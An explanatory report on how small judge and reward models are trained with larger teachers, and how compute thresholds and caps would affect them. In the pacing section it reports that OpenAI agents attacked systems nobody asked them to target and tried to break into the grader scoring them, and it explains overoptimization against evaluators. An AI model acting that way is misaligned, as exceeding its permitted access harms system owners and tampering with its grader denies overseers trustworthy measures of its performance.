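# Small distilled judge and reward models, and what a cap on training compute would do to them

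## What judge models, reward models and compute caps are

Judge models and reward models are AI systems that score or rank the outputs of other AI systems. Both are called *evaluators*, and the model whose answers they assess is called the *generator*. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need evaluators because a model produces far too many answers during training for people to grade. Many evaluators are small, and their makers often train them with help from a much larger model, at a tiny fraction of what the larger model cost.

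A compute cap is a rule that forbids or limits AI training above a set amount of computation. It would first affect the largest training runs, at the companies with the most advanced models. Its effect on evaluators is harder to predict because a small evaluator takes little computation to train, but much of its skill may come from a large model of the kind a cap would block.

### One judgement, two kinds of output

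Suppose a user asks for one sentence about the sea that does not contain the letter u. One answer reads, "The sea is a boundless blue mirror, shimmering under the sun." The other reads, "The sea is a wide body of salt water." The correct verdict is that the second answer is better, because it follows the rule, while the first, though livelier, breaks it four times.

A judge model gives its verdict in text. For this pair, it might first write that "blue" and "sun" contain the forbidden letter, then pick the second answer. In this pairwise format, the model takes a question and two responses and gives a verdict, with or without written reasoning before it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant format for judge models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Some judge models instead rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or sort answers into appropriate and inappropriate.

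A reward model outputs a number for each answer and no words. It takes the question together with one answer at a time, and might give −0.4 to the first sentence about the sea and 1.1 to the second. To turn two such scores into a prediction, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(\text{second answer is better}) = \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

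Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are −0.4 and 1.1, the formula gives about 0.82, or an 82% chance that the second answer is better. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 1.1 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

To find the best of 16 answers, a reward model runs 16 times, once per answer. A judge model that compares pairs needs 15 runs for a knockout tournament and 120 to compare every answer with every other. Each run takes longer if the model writes out its reasoning, but a person can then check that reasoning for mistakes, though the model may not have reached its verdict that way. The distinction between the two forms is not sharp, since developers can convert a judge model's verdicts or ratings into rewards.

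### What developers use evaluators for

The most consequential use of these evaluators is in reinforcement learning. The generator writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Training also passes the evaluator's errors on to the generator. If the evaluator scores long answers slightly too high, thousands of rounds of training will push the generator towards length. Training that continues until the score rises while real quality falls is called *overoptimization*.

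Developers also use evaluators after training. In best-of-N sampling, a generator writes N answers to one question and an evaluator selects the one the user sees. This improves the output without changing the generator, by using more inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model. Malik and colleagues list data filtering as another use, in which a reward model helps decide which texts go into a training set. Developers can also test models with evaluators, for instance by having a judge model compare a new version's answers with the old version's across a large set of questions.

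Some of this work needs no evaluator. A few lines of code can find the letter u, and a program can compare the final number in a calculation with the known result. The rest needs an evaluator to judge questions such as whether a summary is faithful, whether an explanation would mislead a beginner, or whether a plan is good. These are also the questions on which it is hardest to establish how often an evaluator is right.

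### Accuracy and chance

The usual test is a preference benchmark, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known in advance. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used example, contains a question, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. A reward model gets an item right when it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Its *pairwise accuracy* is the share of items it gets right, and guessing at random between the two answers yields 50%.

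Malik and colleagues made the test harder by placing one correct answer among three incorrect ones for most of their 1,865 questions. Guessing then yields 25%, rather than the 50% it yields on pairs. A score of 70% is therefore 60% of the way from guessing to perfect on a best-of-four test, but only 40% of the way on a pairwise test. Best-of-four is also harder because the evaluator has to score the correct answer above all three incorrect ones. If an evaluator got 90% of pairs right and its errors were independent, it would pick the correct answer out of four only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). The true figure would usually be higher because real errors tend to cluster, since an evaluator that underrates a correct answer may rank all three incorrect ones above it.

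The order of the answers can also distort results, because judge models sometimes favour the first or last answer regardless of content. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, takes the common precaution of shuffling the two or four answers before asking the judge to choose the best. Singh and colleagues use a stricter measure, consistent accuracy, which corrects for order. Researchers usually compute it by presenting each pair in both orders and counting a success only when the judge picks the right answer both times. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 50% on ordinary pairwise accuracy and zero on consistent accuracy.

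All of these percentages depend on the answer key. A *gold label* is a verdict based on careful human annotation or a checkable correct answer, and benchmarks meet that standard to varying degrees. In *RewardBench 2*, small programs check whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding a letter, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. For factual accuracy, they relied on two language models that had to agree, with spot checks, so an error that both models made could end up in the key. Some questions have no single best answer, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct replies. On these, an evaluator scores well if it ranks every correct colour above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

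### Small judges, distillation and FLOP

A *frontier judge* is one of the strongest general models of its date, prompted to act as a judge rather than trained for it. A *small judge* is an evaluator with roughly 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or fewer. Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, with 8, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They report that developers often prefer models trained for judging to prompted frontier models, because the trained models perform better at smaller sizes and are less prone to common biases, such as favoring long or polished answers.

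Part of that performance often comes from *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs, labels or probabilities of another, the teacher. A large teacher might write out its reasoning on thousands of pairs of answers, and the student learns to produce similar reasoning and verdicts. The student can learn this one skill without the teacher's size or the vast body of text the teacher learned from. Developers can also train a small judge by reinforcement learning directly on pairs with known verdicts.

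Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten, and $10^{26}$ FLOP is a recurring figure in policy debates. One chip performing a million billion operations per second would need about 3,170 years to perform that many, so companies spread the work over many thousands of chips. A model's training total does not include the computation later used to run it.

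### Compute caps and the 2026 debate

A compute cap would make such a number a ceiling on training. It differs from a threshold that only triggers duties, such as safety tests or reports to a regulator, because a company that fulfils those duties can still train as large a model as it likes. The argument for measuring compute is that it lets a regulator identify the models that deserve attention before anyone knows what they can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument in 2024 because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, though it granted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute has since become a weaker proxy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that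 advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Limits on frontier training came under active discussion in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The more than 1,200 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed draft rules for pacing, which it defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear. The options include temporarily pausing improvements to frontier models and requiring companies to devote fixed shares of their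 computing power to particular uses, for example 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to openly published safety work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the call that autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring their performance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development but makes pacing one of five principles for legislation. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a law could apply that principle either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on new capabilities or by blocking models that pass a capability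 level without adequate safeguards. Amodei favours blocking by capability, but proposes no specific values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

OpenAI's leaders also want limits, but based on a different measure. Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with safeguards demonstrated at each step. The preferred measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. Its logarithm is the *pretraining loss*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had conceded in an earlier company post that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which can drastically raise a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities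 for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model before reinforcement learning begins, and so before most of the evaluators' work is done.

A cap on training FLOP is the simplest of several proposed designs, and the two companies' leaders prefer others. It is still the clearest case for thinking about evaluators, because it separates what needs an enormous training run from what doesn't.

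### Three possible outcomes for evaluators

A cap on new frontier training would leave existing models in place. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could go on using today's systems and researchers could go on studying them. Existing models could also go on serving as teachers and as starting points for small judges. To assess whether that would be enough to keep evaluators improving, improvement can be defined as the rise over time in the accuracy of the best available evaluators, whatever their size, against gold labels on a fixed set of questions and answers that they have not seen in training. The set has to be fixed because a cap would also hold back generators, and an evaluator can look better simply because its task has stopped getting harder.

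By that measure, evaluator progress *halts* if accuracy stays flat once the cap takes effect. It *slows* if accuracy keeps rising, but markedly less quickly than it would have without a cap. It is *redirected* if accuracy rises at close to its former pace, but the gains come from small specialized models instead of new frontier judges. Progress could be both slowed and redirected if small models became the main source of gains while the overall pace dropped, and the useful thing to estimate would then be the size of the drop. The outcome could also differ by subject, for example between mathematics and medical advice.

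A forecast of how reliably AI will tell good outcomes from bad ones depends on whether a compute cap is most likely to halt, slow or redirect progress in judge and reward models. If progress halts, the error rates of today's best evaluators are the best guess for the years of the cap. If it slows, forecasters would need to assume less improvement than the current trend implies. If it is redirected, they would need separate forecasts for different tasks, because specialized judges would improve most where gold labels are plentiful and might hardly improve where the right verdict is hard to establish.

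The answer also affects the case for pacing. Amodei argues that an extra year or two, if used well, would let alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) catch up with capabilities. Pachocki would hold developers at a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Both plans assume that the tools for checking AI can improve while frontier development is held back. Better evaluators would help with that checking, but they would also supply better rewards for reinforcement learning, which would make the generators under the cap more capable.

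## How a small judge is trained with a larger model's help

Developers usually make a small judge by taking an open general-purpose model, such as one of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, and training it further on ranked answers. A larger model can write the answers, rank them, or explain the rankings. Training methods differ in how much of this help they need.

### Ranked pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

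To make a reward model, developers remove the part of a language model that predicts the next word and replace it with a layer that outputs one number. They then show the model many questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and adjust it to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

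Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the model's score, and $\sigma$ of the gap between the two answers' scores is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins. The loss is low when that probability is high.

Early in training, the model might score the lively sentence about the sea, which breaks the rule, at 0.9 and the correct one at 0.4. The gap is then −0.5, the probability is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Later, when the model gives them the scores from the earlier example, −0.4 and 1.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. Training corrects the model most strongly on the pairs it gets wrong, because the strength of each correction equals one minus the probability, which is 0.62 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

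The same property makes wrong labels especially damaging. If a model rightly favours an answer by 4 points, a correct label produces a correction of only 0.018, while a wrong label produces one of 0.98, about 55 times as strong and in the wrong direction. As a reward model improves, a larger share of its remaining training signal therefore comes from mistakes in the data.

Nothing in this loss requires a larger model. It requires labels, and people produce them slowly.

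### How Skywork-Reward-V2 got its labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the company Skywork AI obtained labels for tens of millions of pairs. The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Language models had written prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs, so larger models had influenced the data before any labelling began.

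The work started with a gold set of pairs labelled by humans. Language models first attached notes to each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators then chose the better answer under a strict protocol. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult frontier models, but they weren't allowed to leave the verdict to one.

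Fewer than 20 annotators together labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which implies a total of roughly 100,000. At an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels would have cost between $10,000 and $70,000. The paper gives only an upper bound of 500,000 fully verified pairs.

The team then repeated three steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs that large models had labelled, which they called the silver set, and kept the version that did best on the gold set.
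2. They looked for gold pairs that this reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. A wrong answer brought in up to eight new pairs. A right answer brought in $8(1-p)$, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the better answer. At $p = 0.82$ that makes two.
3. They had a group of large models label the new pairs, after adding similar human-labelled pairs to the prompt as examples. They sampled each model several times, combined its verdicts, and then merged the results across models. The group at first included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search.

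This loop produced roughly a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, the team used no human labour. Each pair came with a label of unknown quality from its original source. If the best reward model from the loop gave that label a probability above 50%, the team kept the pair. Otherwise, the group of large models judged the pair, again with human-labelled examples in the prompt.

Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. To pass, a label had to match this model's preference and that of either the large models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling. People who later checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. The 8-billion-parameter model later led all open reward models on seven benchmarks.

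### Separating quantity, curation and human labels

Liu and colleagues also retrained their models with parts of this process missing, using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores before the first round and after the eighth.

| Training data | Before | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
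| The same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus discarded pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more unfiltered data helped little. It brought a gain of 2.2 points over eight rounds, and a further 12 million unfiltered pairs did not lift the model above its starting version. But about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

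Liu and colleagues estimate that human guidance adds 8 to 9 points, raising the score to 83 from the 74 to 75 reached with automatic filtering. Part of that gain comes from reversing labels, and without the reversed pairs it falls to 4.8 points. Reversal added 4 points to the score with human-guided data but only 0.3 with automatically filtered data, probably because the automatic filter was poor at telling wrong labels from pairs that were merely hard.

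In a separate test of "human guidance", the team started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and varied what information and tools the annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had the notes that language models had written, and 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and frontier models. Most of the benefit of human labels therefore depended on annotators having access to large models.

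The large models also did better with human help. In a one-round test, filtering by large models alone added 0.1 points, which could be noise. Putting similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts added another 0.9. Unaided large models matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without language models. Large models with human guidance and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. This comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because people using large models produced the gold labels.

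These results apply to the labelling models of 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on millions of pairs, and they leave open whether better models could do the labelling without people.

### Copying a teacher's written verdicts

A judge model that explains its verdicts, unlike a reward model, has to learn to write explanations. It usually learns through supervised fine-tuning, in which the small judge is trained to predict each word of a larger model's written verdicts from the preceding words.

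Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges that can write and run code while judging. They first had a larger teacher model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge answers whose correct ranking they already knew. They discarded every attempt that ended in the wrong verdict and trained the student on the roughly 10,000 that remained. They excluded the code's output from the loss so that the student would not simply memorize it. This filtering does not remove attempts that reach the right verdict through bad reasoning.

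Fine-tuning of this kind is common. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists five general-purpose judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters that learned from a frontier teacher or from human votes. The teacher's output can be very short. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training data for 1.7-billion-parameter judges was GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdict on each item of a scoring rubric.

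This method depends on a teacher more than any of the others. People could write the explanations instead, but paying them to write tens of thousands would cost far more than paying for the same number of simple choices. The method also trains the student only on good verdicts, with no examples of bad ones that seem plausible.

### Contrasting right and wrong verdicts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies the bad ones. For each question the student receives a correct verdict $c$ and an incorrect verdict $w$, both with reasoning, and training reduces this loss:

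$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the student would write that text, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the score replaced by how much more likely the student has become to write each verdict.

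The wrong verdicts can be a teacher's real mistakes, or developers can prompt a model to produce them. The company Atla used prompting to train an 8-billion-parameter judge, as *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) explains. It took 577,000 examples with correct verdicts from 16 public datasets and prompted a language model to argue for the correct verdict and, separately, for a wrong one. Where the verdict was a score from 1 to 5, the wrong score was two points off.

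The model did not always argue as instructed. The critique and the verdict did not match in 23.7% of the wrong examples and 0.8% of the right ones. The researchers filtered out the mismatches among the right examples. They also added a second loss term that directly rewards the student for writing the correct text. Training took 16 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

In this version the datasets supply the correct verdicts, so the model that writes the critiques need not be a better judge than the student. It only has to argue competently for a given verdict, which is much less demanding than knowing which answer is right. A mid-sized open model might well be able to do this.

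### Reinforcement learning on gold labels

Reinforcement learning does away with the teacher's explanations altogether. The student writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a few lines of code check the verdict against the gold label. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the student judges the same pair many times. Each attempt earns a reward $R$, and its *advantage* is

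$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The student generates different lines of reasoning, and training reinforces those that tend to end in the right verdict, so no one has to specify how the student should reason.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *J4R* that judges trained this way still often changed their verdict on hard questions when the two answers swapped places. The Salesforce team designed a variant called Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO) to correct this. The student judges each pair 32 times, 16 times in each order. Each attempt's advantage is the sum of two advantages, one relative to the 16 attempts in the same order and one relative to all 32.

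Suppose a judge favours whichever answer comes first. It is right in 12 of 16 attempts when the better answer comes first, and in 4 of 16 when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as separate questions, so it would give a wrong verdict in the harder order an advantage of only −0.58, because most attempts in that order are wrong. The comparison with all 32 attempts adds −1.00, which brings the total to −1.58 and penalises the wrong verdict more heavily even though such mistakes are common in that order.

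The team built a small training set of about 10,000 pairs. They sampled answers to mathematics and logic questions from models with 7, 70 and 72 billion parameters, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Larger models wrote some of the answers, but every label came from the questions' known solutions. The next table shows consistent accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, and how often each judge kept its verdict when the two answers were swapped.

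| Training of the 7-billion-parameter judge | Consistent accuracy (%) | Same verdict in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter teacher's verdicts | 42.9 | 62.9 |
| DPO on the same teacher's verdicts | 46.6 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.0 | 73.4 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 81.1 |

Training the judge to copy its teacher lowered its accuracy, but training it on gold labels raised it. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a larger set of 1,483 pairs, fine-tuning again lowered accuracy, from 37.7% to 33.0%. DPO raised it slightly, to 38.8%, and EIS-GRPO raised it to 45.0%. The finished judge averaged 50.4% over three benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for GPT-4o and 76.6% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

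This is weaker evidence against teachers than it looks. The only teacher in the comparison was Llama 3.1 70B, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues note that many popular general models of its kind judge reasoning rather poorly. A strong reasoning model might have taught the student more. The starting model, CompassJudger-7B, had also already been trained as a judge on a teacher's verdicts. A cleaner test began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and EIS-GRPO raised its average over the three benchmarks from 35.9% to 46.0%. That gain is larger than CompassJudger-7B's, but the final score is lower, so the earlier distillation still helped.

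Specialization also lowered the scores of the judge that started from CompassJudger, from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions. The judge that started from the chat model improved on both.

Xu, Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with a stronger teacher. They trained one version of their code-running judge on 10,000 verdicts from Gemini before reinforcement learning, and another without a teacher. The second version alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, keeping only the shortest or the one with the fewest calls to the code tool. It matched the version with a teacher overall and beat it by 1.2% at 4 billion parameters. Both used about 26,000 pairs, with labels from people, known solutions or automatic checks. Where such labels exist, a teacher's explanations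 seem convenient but not necessary.

Training a judge on a larger model's verdicts can take much less hardware than reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes using both methods to train the same 8-billion-parameter model to judge biomedical answers. Fine-tuning on 48,000 teacher verdicts ran on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Reinforcement learning on 27,000 pairs, with five attempts at each, ran on eight of the newer H100s. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate every attempt before it can learn from it, and even an attempt with a long explanation is only marked right or wrong.

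### Teachers of the same size

Some recent methods give the student more detailed feedback without a larger model. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) address interference between different kinds of judging. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on mathematics, its accuracy on safety questions fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. They therefore used reinforcement learning on gold labels to train three specialists from the same base model, one each for mathematics, code and safety. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model as the student of all three.

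The student writes a critique, and the specialist for that subject assigns a probability to each word. If the specialist gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the student gave it 0.1, the signal is $\log(0.5/0.1)$, or about +1.6, and training makes the student more likely to write that word. The student gets feedback on each step of its own reasoning, including its mistakes. Across two base models, this method gave an average score on eight benchmarks that was 4.6% to 5.6% higher, in relative terms, than reinforcement learning on all the subjects at once.

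*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a pair of answers along with written feedback on why one is better, and the student learns to give the same probabilities without seeing the feedback. The method needs no larger model, but it needs written feedback for every pair, not just a label.

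A judge trained without a teacher in the last stage can still depend on a larger model that taught its base model earlier. One of the base models in *RM-OPD*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

### Reading a score from a small model's internal states

A small model's internal activity may also contain more information about an answer's quality than its written verdict does. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with INSPECTOR, which leaves the small model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on that activity.

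The researchers first had Llama-3-8B answer questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and a science benchmark, GPQA. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as logic and factual accuracy. They then gave the same question, answer and scoring instructions to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the numbers inside each layer. They typically averaged these numbers over all the words, compressed them to 50 values and trained a classifier, often plain logistic regression, to predict DeepSeek-V3's score. Most classifiers needed fewer than 100 examples per score level.

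The classifiers were good at separating high-quality answers from low-quality ones, with F1 scores from about 64% to 96%, but worse at predicting the exact score, with F1 scores from 36% to 65%. F1 combines how many of a classifier's picks are right with how many of the right cases it finds. Written verdicts from the same models were usually much worse. When the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged the logic of answers on MATH, it reached 51% in writing and 84% through the classifier.

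The classifiers did much worse when the researchers trained them on one mathematics benchmark and tested them on the other. F1 for high against low quality fell to between 24% and 63%, whereas the same model had previously scored between 72% and 93% on those benchmarks. Li and colleagues call the new results comparable to the original ones, but six of the ten were below 50%, which is about what guessing would give.

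INSPECTOR takes little compute to run because the small model doesn't generate any text. Every training label still comes from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and is treated as correct. Human gold labels could replace these, and they would not cost much because each classifier is trained on few examples.

### When a stronger teacher stops helping

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a better teacher is more useful only up to a point. Its experiments covered pretraining, in which a student learns general language by copying the teacher's probabilities for every next word, but not the fine-tuning of judges. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters.

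They found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own pretraining loss, $L_T$. The student's loss $L_S$ follows a formula of this form:

$$L_S = L_T + g \cdot \left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the amount of training text, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the experiments. The second term measures how imperfectly the student imitates its teacher. It shrinks with a larger student or more text, but the factor $g$ rises as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to copy.

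As the teacher improves, the fall in $L_T$ at first outweighs the rise in $g$, so the student improves too. Past a certain point, the rise in $g$ outweighs the fall in $L_T$, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. Where it begins depends on how good the teacher is relative to what the student could have learned without one, so the difference in size alone does not determine it.

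Distillation works better than ordinary pretraining when the teacher already exists or will train several students, and when the compute used to train the student is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary pretraining does as well. Developers who would have to train a teacher first, and who want only one student, get a better model if they use all their compute to train the student directly.

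The finding about compute applies fairly easily to judges, since their makers nearly always use a teacher that someone else has already trained. The capacity gap is harder to apply, because Busbridge's students learned a whole language from probabilities, whereas a judge in training starts out as a capable model and copies some thousands of verdicts, often ones that its makers have checked against gold labels. The *J4R* comparison doesn't establish whether judges have a similar gap, because it used a single teacher whose own judgement may have been the problem. If they do, an 8-billion-parameter student would gain less from each new frontier model than that model's own improvement suggests, and would lose less if that model were never built.

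## What compute caps count, and where a small judge falls

Building a judge with 8 billion parameters involves three very different amounts of computation. Training the judge itself takes at most a few times $10^{21}$ FLOP. Pretraining its base model can take more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and training a frontier teacher takes even more. Whether a compute rule affects the judge depends on which of these amounts regulators count and where they set the threshold.

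The laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers that cross a threshold, but they don't cap compute. Caps exist only as proposals.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

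A lower figure helps to decide which models the Act treats as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, though this is not an absolute rule. A judge model can meet the second condition, but a reward model would probably fail it, however much compute its training used.

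Most small judges are modified versions of another company's model, and a separate test applies to them. Whoever modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the result once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Even above the threshold, the duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The same analysis warns that some institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it with far less compute.

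Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the $10^{25}$ threshold. A developer that starts from existing weights must add the compute that went into them. A developer that trains on synthetic data that isn't public must also add the compute used to generate that data, including any it discarded. So if a company's private teacher model writes 100,000 verdicts and the company keeps the 60,000 correct ones, it counts the compute used to write all 100,000.

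The count does not include the compute used to train the teacher, and it can also leave out evaluations used only to diagnose a model. The compute used to train a reward model does not count towards the generator that learns from it, but the compute used to run the reward model during the generator's training presumably does.

The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must publish a report with each new model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with nearly the same definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The count includes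 later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million in compute (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed this clause. The new definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not mention distillation.

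The original clause would not have covered small judges. Training one usually costs thousands of dollars, not millions, and the clause applied only to students with capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's. An 8-billion-parameter judge might match its teacher at comparing answers, but not at most other tasks. The amended law also covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general output, and a specialized judge hardly fits that definition.

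### A draft treaty that would ban large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP. The first limit is below the roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model of 2025.

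Any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to submit its code and data, inspectors from both countries would have to give written permission at the site, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. Developers could train below that threshold without permission.

The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so if a new judge is built on an existing open model, only the judge's own training would count. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could also keep using older models, including as teachers, even those trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Regulators can't realistically stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but Scher and colleagues think they can prevent large modifications.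 Labelling answers with an existing teacher doesn't change any parameters, so it falls outside the draft's definition of a training run.

MIRI's team chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so a $10^{24}$ FLOP training run will produce a more capable model when the treaty begins than it does today.

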